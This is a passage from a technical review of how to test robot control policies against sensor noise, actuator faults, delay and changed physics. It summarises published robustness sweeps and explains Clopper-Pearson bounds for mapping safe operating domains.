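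| Blur | $K_w * I_k$ | Poor focus, dirt on the lens |
| Lighting | $\lambda I_k$, cut off at the brightest value | Time of day, shadows |

Gaussian noise is unbounded and occasionally produces an error of three or four standard deviations, whereas uniform noise stays between $-b$ and $b$. The two are hard to compare at the same nominal level because the uniform noise has a standard deviation of only $b/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,b$. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they added noise to the reward signal during training, pairing a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.5 with uniform limits of ±0.866. In their sensor tests, however, they paired a standard deviation of 0.10 with limits of ±0.10, so the uniform noise was milder. In *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues found that the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the point robot failed in 48% of episodes with uniform noise at level 0.10 on sensors and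 actuators, compared with the 68% given earlier for Gaussian noise. The same mismatch may explain part of this difference.

To model dropout, the evaluator has to decide what the policy receives while a reading is missing. Repeating the last reading gives the policy a slightly outdated value, while substituting zero can place a drone at the origin of its map, which could be 50 metres from its true position. The length of the gap matters too, since a policy can cope much more easily with a sensor that loses one reading in ten at random than with one that loses ten in a row.

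Some inputs to a policy do not come from a sensor. In a benchmark where robot hands play the piano, *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the observed hands and keys but not to the fingering targets, because those come from the score. Similarly, a delivery drone is given its destination, so adding noise to every number in its observation would also test how it handles a destination that keeps moving.

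Camera disturbances are hard to put on a common scale. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy and found that the strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. The size of the pixel change is therefore a poor measure of severity, and it is better to record the blur radius or brightness factor itself.

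### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Noise that takes a new, independent value at every step is the easiest kind to program and often the easiest for a controller to survive. Suppose each reading has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The mean of $n$ such errors has standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so over 100 readings it is $s/10$. If the error is instead a constant bias of size $s$, the mean of 100 readings is still off by $s$. Slowly varying errors fall in between. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean of 100 has a standard deviation of about $0.41\,s$.

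A policy with memory or a filter placed in front of the policy can average out sensor noise. Without either, the policy reacts only to its latest reading and passes every error on to the motors, and only the machine's inertia smooths the errors out.

The toy machine from earlier shows what this does to a safe domain. At its nominal growth factor of $r = 1.2$, it recovers from any start within 5 of the target. Now let something outside the machine, such as wind, add a push $w_k$ at every step. From a positive start $x_0$, with the policy pushing back at full strength, the machine recovers if

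$$x_0 + \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{w_k}{r^{\,k+1}} \;<\; \frac{1}{r-1}$$

A steady outward push of 0.5 makes the sum $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, which halves the range of recoverable starts from 5 to 2.5. If the pushes are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the sum has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{r^2-1}$, or about 0.75. The edge of the recoverable range then typically shifts by about 0.75 and is equally likely to move outwards or inwards. Averaging works less well here than in the first example because the machine magnifies early pushes at every later step, so they count for more.

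*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with a simulated cart balancing a pole. It tested independent noise, a step (a constant error that begins two control steps into the episode and stays), an impulse lasting two control steps, and sawtooth and triangle waves. Even a small step did far more damage than the independent noise, while a brief impulse in the observations had little effect at any size.

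Real sensors usually have a bias, a slow drift and independent noise. An evaluator who models only the independent noise will map a safe domain that is too large. The evaluator can correct this without running extra episodes by sampling a bias at the start of each episode, holding it until the end, and adding the independent noise to it.

### Errors between the command and the motor

Motors have limits, so somewhere between policy and machine the system clips the command, cutting it off at the largest value the motor accepts. Noise can enter on either side of this step:

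$$u_k = \mathrm{clip}(a_k + \eta_k) \qquad \text{or} \qquad u_k = \mathrm{clip}(a_k) + \eta_k$$

Noise added before the action is clipped represents an error in the signal that reaches the motor, and noise added after clipping represents an error in the force that the motor delivers. The two versions differ most when the policy commands full power. Suppose the limit is 1, the command is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise added before clipping can only weaken the action, whose average falls to 0.96. Noise added afterwards leaves the average at 1 but sometimes produces a force of 1.1 or 1.2, which the real motor might not be able to deliver. Chen and colleagues use both versions in different tests. The evaluator should also check whether the simulator clips the action again before applying it, because that would make the two versions nearly the same.

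Three other actuator errors are persistent:

$$u_k = \kappa\, a_k, \qquad u_k = a_k + \beta, \qquad u_k = \mathrm{clip}(a_k,\, -c,\, c)$$

A gain $\kappa$ below 1 weakens every command by the same proportion, as a worn propeller or a low battery might. An offset $\beta$ makes the actuator pull to one side. Saturation at a reduced limit $c$ leaves weaker commands unchanged but caps stronger ones. A controller that uses feedback can often compensate for lost gain by issuing larger commands, as long as it has power in reserve, but it cannot compensate for saturation this way. For the toy machine, a motor that saturates at 0.7 has the same effect as the weaker policy described earlier.

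### Delay and altered control rate

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) attribute delays to slow sensors and actuators, safety checks that run before the machine carries out an action, and actions that take time to have their full effect. They simulate a delay with a buffer that holds back each observation or action for $n$ steps.

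For a policy that reacts only to its latest observation, the two kinds of delay come to the same thing. Whether the observation arrives $n$ steps late or the action does, the machine carries out

$$u_k = \pi(x_{k-n})$$

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that both kinds of delay had similar effects when they trained policies under them, with a subtle difference in which action the reward was attached to. Apart from the first few steps, that difference disappears when the evaluator tests a finished policy and scores the true state, so sweeping both would be wasteful. A delay that affects only some sensors has a different effect, because it mixes readings from different times. If a drone's camera lags by 100 milliseconds and its gyroscope by 2, the policy receives a combination of readings that was never true at one moment.

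Delay can make a controller unstable even with perfect sensors and motors. The toy machine's policy normally cancels its whole error in one step. With a delay of one step, it corrects an error that has since changed, overshoots, and ends up swinging a little more than 1 to either side of the target without settling.

Readers need the control rate to convert a delay in steps into time. One step is 8 milliseconds for the simulated hopping robot of Chen and colleagues and 20 milliseconds for their humanoid. A sensor lag of 20 milliseconds is two and a half steps on the hopping robot, which a simple buffer cannot represent. Chen and colleagues therefore store past observations with their times and interpolate between them, but their action delays are still in whole steps.

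The control rate can also vary, for instance when a busy onboard computer sends commands late and the motors keep carrying out the old one. One test in *RobustRLlib* lengthens each control interval by a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. The mean of this distribution differs between episodes and lies between 2.5 and 20 milliseconds. The simulator holds each command until the longer interval ends.

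### Changes in the physics

Dynamics operators change $f$, usually by scaling a physical parameter such as mass, friction or motor strength. How often the value changes matters as much as its size. The evaluator can fix it or redraw it for each episode, as in the car tests described earlier, or vary it on a schedule within the episode. Another kind of operator leaves the parameters unchanged and applies a brief external force to the machine.

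Wear that builds up over months calls for a value that stays fixed during each run. A propeller doesn't noticeably wear during a six-minute flight, so the evaluator tests several fixed levels of wear. Schedules, which vary the value over time, suit changes within a run, such as a battery running down or a tank emptying.

An evaluator who draws values at random has to choose a distribution, and this choice has large effects when the range is wide. In one test that Chen and colleagues took from earlier work on robot arms, the arm's mass varies between 0.03 and 32 times normal. Drawing the multiplier uniformly would make about 97% of the arms heavier than normal. They instead draw it uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which makes light and heavy arms about equally common.

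Their tests of motor strength show how much difference the schedule makes. In one, the hopping robot's motors stay at 80% of normal strength throughout. In another, the strength falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, the longest an episode can last. In a third, it cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. All three reach 80%, but in the second the average loss over a full episode is only 10%, and a robot that falls over early never reaches the full loss. The midpoint of a cycle also matters. One of Gu and colleagues' schedules varies gravity between 9.81 and 19.62 metres per second squared, so gravity is normal only at the lowest point of the cycle and averages one and a half times normal.

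Pushes need the most detailed description. For the hopping robot, Chen and colleagues apply 60 newtons to the torso for 12 steps out of every 250, from a random side. The same force applied over 120 steps would be a different test. Where the force acts also matters. Glossop and colleagues tap the top of the pole in their cart experiment but apply wind to a drone's centre of mass, where it moves the drone without tipping it.

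### Choosing units and converting a data sheet

A noise level of 0.05 can mean at least three things. GS and colleagues scale noise to the full range of each variable. In one version, Chen and colleagues scale it to each variable's observed standard deviation, which measures how much the variable moves in normal operation. Glossop and colleagues use physical units, with metres and radians for sensor errors and newtons for forces.

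Suppose a data sheet gives a position sensor's accuracy as ±6 cm. If this is a limit that 95% of errors fall within, and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation is $6/1.96$, or about 3 cm. If it is a hard limit and errors are equally likely anywhere inside it, the standard deviation is $6/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5 cm. Take 3 cm and a range of 20 metres, as in the earlier example, and a drone whose position has a standard deviation of 2 metres in ordinary flights:

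| Unit | Calculation | This sensor's level | Error at a level of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | none | 0.03 | 5 cm |
| Share of the full range | 0.03 / 20 | 0.0015 | 1 m |
| Share of the observed standard deviation | 0.03 / 2 | 0.015 | 10 cm |

Data sheets for gyroscopes and accelerometers often give a noise density, in units per square root of a hertz, instead of a standard deviation. Multiplying the density by the square root of the bandwidth gives an approximate standard deviation. For example, a gyroscope with a density of 0.01 degrees per second per root hertz and a bandwidth of 100 hertz has noise of about 0.1 degrees per second. Data sheets usually list the bias separately, and the evaluator should enter it as a bias rather than add it to the noise.

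Relative scales are convenient in a benchmark because one number can cover dozens of sensors. But some variables, such as speed in a simulator, have no natural upper limit, so someone has to invent a range. The observed standard deviation depends on which controller was flying. A steady controller keeps the drone's tilt nearly constant, so its standard deviation is small and the test adds less noise than it would for a jerky controller. To compare two policies fairly, the evaluator should compute the standard deviations once, from one set of reference flights, and use them for both. Physical units are the safest choice for a map that will be compared with a real machine.

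### Random and worst-case disturbances

The operators so far mostly draw their errors without regard to what the policy is doing. A worst-case disturbance has the same size limit but takes whatever values do the most harm. If every error $\delta_{k,i}$ in signal $i$ at step $k$ has to stay within $\epsilon$, the worst-case failure probability is

$$p_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon) = \sup_{|\delta_{k,i}| \le \epsilon} \Pr(F = 1)$$

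where the supremum runs over every way of choosing the errors, including ways that react to the current state. Random noise rarely comes close to the harmful combinations. With ten sensors, the chance that ten independent errors all point in the harmful direction at a given step is 1 in 1,024, and a dangerous sequence may need this to happen for many steps in a row. In the toy machine, the worst push of size 0.5 is the steady outward one, which moves the edge of recovery by 2.5. If a coin toss decides the direction of each push instead, the edge typically moves by 0.75.

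A worst-case result requires a search for the errors that most harm the particular policy under test. GS and colleagues call one of their noise types adversarial, although it uses neither the policy's parameters nor its gradients (which would show how its action changes with its input). On the car task, plain PPO failed in 20% of episodes with this noise limited to 0.06 on the sensors, about the same as with no noise. It failed in 65% with uniform random noise at a level of 0.05. The worst case can't be milder than random noise within the same limits, so either the attack was weak or the two levels are on different scales. In both cases, we can learn little from these figures about how the policy would perform under errors chosen specifically to make it fail.

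Attack methods differ in how thoroughly they search for harmful perturbations. Gu and colleagues ask a language model to alter the observed state whenever the reward has gone up. Two simple rules in *RobustRLlib* oppose or redirect the action the policy has just chosen, without optimising anything. A stronger method in *RobustRLlib* searches within the perturbation limit for the observation that changes the policy's action the most, which requires access to the policy's network. This method may still miss the worst case, because the largest change in one action isn't always the one that leads to a crash 50 steps later.

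A more thorough approach is to train a second network, the adversary, which is rewarded when the controller fails. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) describes several earlier methods that train adversaries to apply forces or to corrupt actions and observations. An evaluator who cannot see inside the policy can also do this, because the adversary can learn from the outcomes of episodes, but training then takes many more episodes.

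With any such search, a successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a harmful error. The evaluator needs a mathematical proof to rule out all harmful errors within the limit.

The choice of what the adversary may alter is also a limitation. Queeney and colleagues point out that a policy made robust to one type of disturbance, such as a force or a changed mass, may still be vulnerable to types that nobody modelled. Their alternative allows any change in the physics that stays close enough to the nominal version. They measure closeness by how far the change moves the possible next states, weighted by probability. The physics can also differ independently for every combination of state and action. This is harsher than one unknown mass that stays the same throughout an episode, so a controller may fail in this worst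 case and still be safe for every mass in the range.

Worst-case tests are essential if someone might tamper with the sensors. For ordinary noise they are usually too pessimistic, because ordinary noise isn't chosen to make the drone crash. Testing with a persistent bias is a good compromise, because such a bias can occur naturally and does much of the damage that an adversary would.

### Writing a disturbance down so that others can repeat it

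A description such as "We added 5% sensor noise" leaves nearly all of the choices above unspecified. Chen and colleagues specify every disturbance with seven fields, all required except the schedule. The table shows the values of these fields for two disturbances of a drone.

| Field | What it fixes | Biased position sensor | Fading motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters the loop | Observation | Dynamics |
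| Factor | The quantity it alters | Horizontal position | Motor strength |
| Mode | How the disturbance is built | Stochastic | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | How far it departs from nominal | Uniform within ±0.5 m | From 100% to 80% |
| Resampling rule | When it takes a new value | At the start of each episode | Never |
| Schedule | How it changes during the episode | None | Linear over 1,000 steps |
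| Seed | The starting point of the random numbers | 17 | 17, though nothing here is random |

The possible sources are observations, actions, dynamics, rewards or costs, latency, and semantics, which is the toolkit's term for changes to the scene or task, such as different lighting or a goal in a new place. Reward noise matters only while a policy is learning, so tests of a finished policy can leave it out. The modes are stochastic, adversarial, parametric (a value the evaluator sets directly), non-stationary, and a composition of several disturbances. Chen and colleagues ran 273 concrete specifications of this kind.

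With the same seed, another evaluator can reproduce the exact sequence of errors. Seeds also make comparisons between policies more precise, because both can be tested on the same errors. Each episode within a condition still needs its own random draws, because repeating one sequence 10,000 times would be close to running a single test. The seven fields do not cover everything that affects the result, so the evaluator should also record the distribution of starting states, the simulator version, and whether actuator noise is added before or after clipping.

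The earlier toolkit by Gu and colleagues already had most of these features. It offers more than 60 simulated tasks and three *disruptors*, which act on observations (including the observed reward), actions and the environment. A disruptor can add random noise, act as an adversary, change the machine's internal physics or disturb its surroundings. It can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments, and users can run several at once. According to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Gu's toolkit has no latency tests, although the suite that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020 had them.

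### Combining disturbances

Varying one disturbance at a time makes it easy to see what causes a failure, but it leaves combinations untested. Suppose the toy machine starts between −3 and 3. If the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the machine recovers from any start within 3.3, so no episode fails. If the motor instead saturates at 0.7, it recovers from any start within 3.5, and again no episode fails. With both changes together, it recovers only from within $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3, and 22% of episodes fail. Both changes reduce the motor's spare strength, but either one alone leaves enough to recover from every start.

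In two tests by Chen and colleagues, combined disturbances also hurt real controllers more than any of the components did alone. One of these tests varied friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, torque noise and action delay all at once, using ranges from an existing humanoid robot project.

The order of the operators can change the outcome. Suppose the policy outputs 1.5, the motor accepts at most 1, and wear has reduced the gain to 0.8. If clipping comes first, the motor delivers $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, but if the gain comes first, the command becomes $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ and is clipped to 1. *RobustRLlib* therefore stores a combination of disturbances as an ordered list. Each disturbance has its own stream of random numbers, so adding one doesn't alter the draws of the others. In Xu and colleagues' piano benchmark, each disturbance in a combination also has its own distribution, size and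 frequency.

Ten disturbances at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, too many to test. A reasonable plan is to test each disturbance alone, then pairs that reduce the same margin, such as payload with motor wear or delay with a lower control rate. The evaluator can then test a few realistic combinations based on how disturbances vary together in the operating records, such as cold weather with weak batteries and strong wind. When a combination fails, the evaluator can rerun it with one disturbance removed at a time to find which ones the failure depends on.

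## What published sweeps have found

In a sweep, an evaluator runs policies under a series of conditions and records how their results change. An evaluator can't determine a new controller's safe domain from published sweeps of other controllers, but those sweeps suggest which disturbances to test with the most episodes. Most report only an average score or success rate for each condition, which isn't enough for a domain map.

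### Early tests on a cart-pole and a drone

In 2022, Glossop and colleagues compared two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two meant to produce robust policies, RARL and RAP, on the cart-pole task. RARL trains the policy against an adversary that tries to destabilize the machine, and RAP uses a whole population of adversaries. The researchers then injected each of the five disturbance shapes described earlier into the observations, the actions or the outside forces on the pole. They ran 25 episodes of at most 250 steps at each level of each disturbance, all from the same starting state.

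The score was close to 1 while the pole stood upright at the centre and fell towards 0 as the pole moved away from that position. It was an average over the steps the episode lasted, so a policy that dropped the pole early lost no points for the steps it missed.

The policies generally tolerated disturbances to their actions best. PPO kept a nearly ideal score with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart. Brief impulses were an exception, because they toppled the pole when applied to the actions but did little harm when applied to the observations. Sawtooth and triangle waves in the observations quickly drove every policy's score to zero, and random taps on the pole lowered scores steadily as the taps grew stronger.

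RARL and RAP did no better overall than PPO. Adding independent noise during training didn't help much either. Policies trained with little or no noise almost always scored best, even in noisy tests. Observation noise during training pushed the score close to zero.

Glossop and colleagues also had a simulated drone follow a circle with a half-metre radius. PPO, RARL and RAP again performed alike, except that each robust method did slightly better against the kind of disturbance it had trained on. Drones lighter than normal strayed further from the circle than heavier ones, so an evaluator who varied mass only by adding payload would have missed the larger errors.

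### A larger sweep in 2026

*RobustRLlib*, the toolkit that supplied many of the operators in the previous section, came with a much larger sweep of 273 configurations. In the main part, Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 of these configurations, which covered walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran every policy for 20 episodes per condition. They normalized scores across tasks so that 0 usually represents the performance of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference.

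Chen and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels. For the hopping robot, gravity was 10% above or below normal at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Both robust and standard methods did worse at the most severe level than at the mildest, and the robust methods' lead fell from 10.3 points to 5.1. Almost all of these conditions change the physics, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. The lead therefore doesn't show how the methods compare under sensor noise or delay, which they tested separately.

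In those tests, the hopping robot faced 22 disturbances. Among policies that learned by trial and error in the simulator, one trained with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics from episode to episode, handled changed physics best. It also handled delayed actions best, although its training had not included them. ATLA-SA, which trains a policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations, performed best under both observation and action disturbances. The disturbances a method was meant to handle were therefore a poor guide to the ones it handled best. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which may explain some of its success with noisy sensors.

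In the last nine configurations, Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and the strongest method that learns only from recorded data under several kinds of disturbance, first separately and then all together. Changed physics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delay was the second most damaging disturbance for the hopping robot, which lost about two thirds of its score when its actions arrived one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. A robot arm that pushes an object to a target lost about a quarter of its score when the target moved by 25 centimetres. With all the disturbances at once, both policies fell below half their nominal score.

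### Why the two studies differ on robust training

The disagreement is smaller than the headline results suggest. Glossop and colleagues based their finding of no benefit mainly on comparisons between PPO and adversarial training. Their supplementary tests include domain randomization, which helped greatly on the cart-pole. The table gives the tracking error (lower is better) for PPO policies trained on different ranges of pole length. The ranges for pole mass and cart mass widened with the range of pole length.

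| Pole length in training | Nominal | All three parameters × 1.5 | All three × 8 | Taps on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.18 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.15 | 11.4 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

At 1.5 times normal, the pole's length is 0.75, which is outside the narrow training range but inside the two wider ones. The error drops from 11.4 with the narrow range to 0.33 with a wider one. At eight times normal, the length is outside every range and all four policies do badly. The wider ranges also helped against taps, which were not included in any policy's training. On the drone, domain randomization had no clear advantage, and the policy never learned to follow the circle as closely as plain PPO did. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the ranges are harder to tune on a more complex machine.

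The lead in *RobustRLlib* also shrinks when Chen and colleagues compare methods with the algorithms they build on. The 10.3 and 5.1 points compare all the robust methods with all the standard ones, and some robust methods build on a strong standard algorithm. The average gain over the underlying algorithms ranged from −0.1 to +6.6 points across the five families of methods. Even these gains may be overstated for some methods, because ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million.

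For the walking robots, domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, the same departure from normal as in the mildest test level. Both studies are consistent with robust training helping most when test conditions resemble training conditions, so an evaluator learns more from the vendor's training ranges than from a claim that the controller is robust.

### High performance without a safe episode

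Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, and here they scored safety separately. An episode counted as safe if the arm's total penalty for straining against its joint limits stayed below 20. They tested controllers from three training seeds under 14 conditions beyond the training ranges, such as a heavier cabinet, a stickier handle or delayed actions, with 128 episodes per condition.

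PPO with domain randomization scored 99.6% on opening the drawer, but none of its episodes stayed within the safety budget. SPiDR, which penalizes safety costs during training and adds a margin for uncertain physics, also scored 99.6% and stayed within budget in 84% of episodes. Under the combined definition of failure used for domain maps, PPO with domain randomization fails in every episode and SPiDR in at least 16%, both well above a 5% threshold.

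A simulated humanoid showed a similar gap. The two policies with the highest performance scores kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

### Policies that take images and instructions

Many newer robot policies, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Chen and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Its score fell to 0.33 of nominal under the strongest blur and to 0.95 under the largest change in gravity. The score measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse, so neither number gives a failure rate.

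Most sweeps of these policies build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks on which the best open models succeed 93 to 98% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the objects' layout, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. It tested ten models, four of which appear here with their success rates in per cent.

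| Model | Unaltered | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Image noise | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 80.0 |

The four models score within three points of each other on the unaltered tasks but differ by more than 50 points when the main camera moves. Only one of the first two also has a camera on the arm's wrist, which keeps the gripper in view when the main camera moves.

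Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success by only 25 points on average, but further tests suggested that the models made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to carry on with the original task. A flat result in a sweep can mean that the policy does not use the disturbed input, and an evaluator can check this by blanking that input.

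Scores on this benchmark have since risen a lot. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported a policy that succeeds on 87.8% of the altered tasks and 98.2% of the unaltered ones. It reaches 96.2% with altered starting poses, which were the weak point of most 2025 models. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain harder. Another policy, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 80.0% on the altered tasks and 96.8% on the unaltered ones without training on the altered versions.

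Training on altered scenes has a narrow effect. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that this further-trained model did better than the ordinary one when they moved or turned the main camera or changed its field of view. The two models scored within two points of each other on everything else, including a displaced wrist camera.

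### Hardware faults, delay and pose errors

*LIBERO-Plus* leaves out errors in executing actions. *RobustVLA* (2025) includes them among its 17 disturbances to actions, observations, surroundings and instructions. Two larger sweeps followed in the autumn of 2026.

Cui and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, such as camera mounts, calibration, motor gain, control rate and worn gripper pads. They tested nine models under 210 conditions, with 500 episodes each. For the eight models that ran every task, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest of five levels, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. At the middle level, moving the main camera reduced success the most. Success was 44.8% with the camera moved 20 degrees around the workspace and 20% nearer or farther away.

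*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against 22 disturbances at three strengths, with 200 episodes per setting. Success rates were 79 to 97% on the undisturbed tasks and averaged 40 to 63% under disturbance. The worst disturbance was an obstruction covering part of the image, under which models kept an average of 33% of their undisturbed success rate. Under motion blur they kept an average of 46%, but individual models ranged from 2% to 69%, so the average is little help in predicting how a new model will perform.

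Delay had a more consistent effect. In *LIBERO-MOR*, all seven models got worse as the delay grew, and with actions five steps late they kept only 16 to 45% of their undisturbed success. Randomly dropping up to a fifth of the commands hurt every model less than delay did. These results, along with the falls of the hopping robot and the humanoid, are strong reasons to test delay in a large share of the episodes, whatever the type of policy.

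A slower control rate can be just as harmful. Cui and colleagues ran policies trained at 20 commands per second at 5 per second, and average success fell to 15.3%. They traced the cause in one recorded sequence. At the normal rate, the arm completes about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policy learns to command much larger movements than it needs. At the slow rate, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT also plans eight commands from each set of images, so at 5 per second it acts for 1.6 seconds without new images. Giving it new images more often raised its success from 10% to 80% of nominal, while quadrupling the time limit raised it to only 21%.

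The two sweeps found different effects from noise in the hand position and angle that the arm reports to the policy. In *LIBERO-RIG*, noise of 1 cm and 2 degrees changed average success by 0.1 percentage points. In *LIBERO-MOR*, pose noise was the second most harmful disturbance and reduced success to 39% of its undisturbed level. *LIBERO-MOR* used stronger noise, at 1 to 5 cm and 5 to 15 degrees, but this probably does not fully explain the difference. Most models in *LIBERO-RIG* lost little success even at 5 cm and 8 degrees, and both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

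Cui and colleagues found that the effect of noise depends on where it enters the system. Three of their nine models never use the reported pose, and most of the others rely mainly on images of the arm. When only the policy received noise, the arm's low-level controller still had the true joint positions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes under 2 cm of this noise, but in only 47% of 100 episodes when the researchers fed the noise to the controller. A faulty joint sensor would mislead both the policy and the controller, so a realistic test has to add noise to both. *LIBERO-MOR* describes its noise as acting on the policy's input, so the conflict remains unresolved.

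### Disturbances in combination

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances, running 2,000 trials for each pair. Success rates were consistently lower than predicted by assuming that the two disturbances act independently. Under that assumption, two disturbances that each leave 80% of nominal success would together leave 64%.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tracked individual outcomes for 400 starts, each a combination of task, starting state and disturbance settings. They ran each start under six disturbances separately and then under all six at once, for six policies at three severities. The disturbances affected the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, actuators and instruction. Some starts survived each disturbance on its own but failed under the combination, while others failed at least one of the separate tests but passed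 the combined one. In the most affected case, 34.5% of starts changed in one of these two ways. Because the two kinds of change can cancel out, the averages can look as expected while up to 29% of individual outcomes differ.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If every run had an independent 10% chance of failing, whatever the disturbance, 47% of starts would fail at least one of the six single-disturbance tests, and 90% of those would pass the combined test. Only about 5% of starts would pass all six and then fail the combined test. Failing only the combined test is therefore better evidence of a real interaction than passing it after failing a single-disturbance test. Sawada and Kasahara found similar rates when they reran the policies that act partly at random, but chance would also produce similar rates in both runs. For one policy at the mildest severity, 75% of the failures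 in the combined test came from starts that had passed all six single-disturbance tests.

### How little a clean result proves

A policy that passes every test episode in a condition may still fail sometimes. The next table shows how high its true failure rate could be, at 90% confidence, given the number of episodes each study ran per condition. The next section gives the formula.

| Study | Episodes per condition | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
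|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed*, on the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks | 1 | 90% |
| *RobustRLlib*, main sweep | 20 | 10.9% |
| Glossop and colleagues | 25 | 8.8% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | 200 | 1.1% |
| *LIBERO-RIG* | 500 | 0.5% |

Twenty episodes without a failure are too few to show that a controller meets a 5% failure threshold. The 20 episodes from each of the five training seeds in *RobustRLlib* cannot be pooled into 100, because each seed produces a different policy and a customer receives only one. Running 10,030 altered tasks once each gives a precise average over the whole set but almost no information about any single condition.

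Large episode counts make average success look more certain than it is, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Cui and colleagues used 168,000 episodes to compute a 95% interval for average success at the middle level. The interval was 76.5 to 76.9% when they treated episodes as independent, and 74.2 to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide, when they treated each task as the independent unit. The wider interval applies if the robot will also have to do similar tasks that were not in the test.

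The average failure rate over all tasks can also be below a threshold when the rate on some tasks is above it. Of the eight models in *LIBERO-RIG*, π0.5 had the highest average success rate under disturbance. With the main camera moved by only 5 degrees, it failed in 4.75% of 2,000 episodes, just under a 5% threshold. In the 500 episodes with the longest tasks, it failed 10.8% of the time.

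## Testing a grid of conditions and bounding the failure rate

Unlike most of the published sweeps, a domain map needs a verdict at every tested condition and a known risk that the verdict is wrong. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a few levels on each axis of the candidate range. Every combination of levels is one grid point.
2. Fix the number of episodes, $N$, and run that many independent episodes at each grid point.
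3. Count the failed episodes, $k$, at each point.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the failure probability from $k$ and $N$.
5. Pass the point if the bound is at most $p^*$.

The levels on each axis should include the nominal value, a value typical of ordinary use and the limit of the candidate range. GS and colleagues used three levels of sensor noise and three of actuator noise, which makes nine grid points.

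### The Clopper-Pearson bound

If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ independent episodes comes from the binomial distribution, and it shrinks as $p$ grows. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound $p_U$ is the value of $p$ at which this chance has shrunk to $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{N-j} = \delta$$

If the true failure probability were above $p_U$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ trials would be less than $\delta$. The confidence level is $1-\delta$, so $\delta = 0.1$ gives 90% confidence. The bound $p_U$ equals the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$, which any statistics package or spreadsheet can compute.

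When no episode fails, the sum has a single term, $(1-p_U)^N = \delta$, and the bound is

$$p_U = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$$

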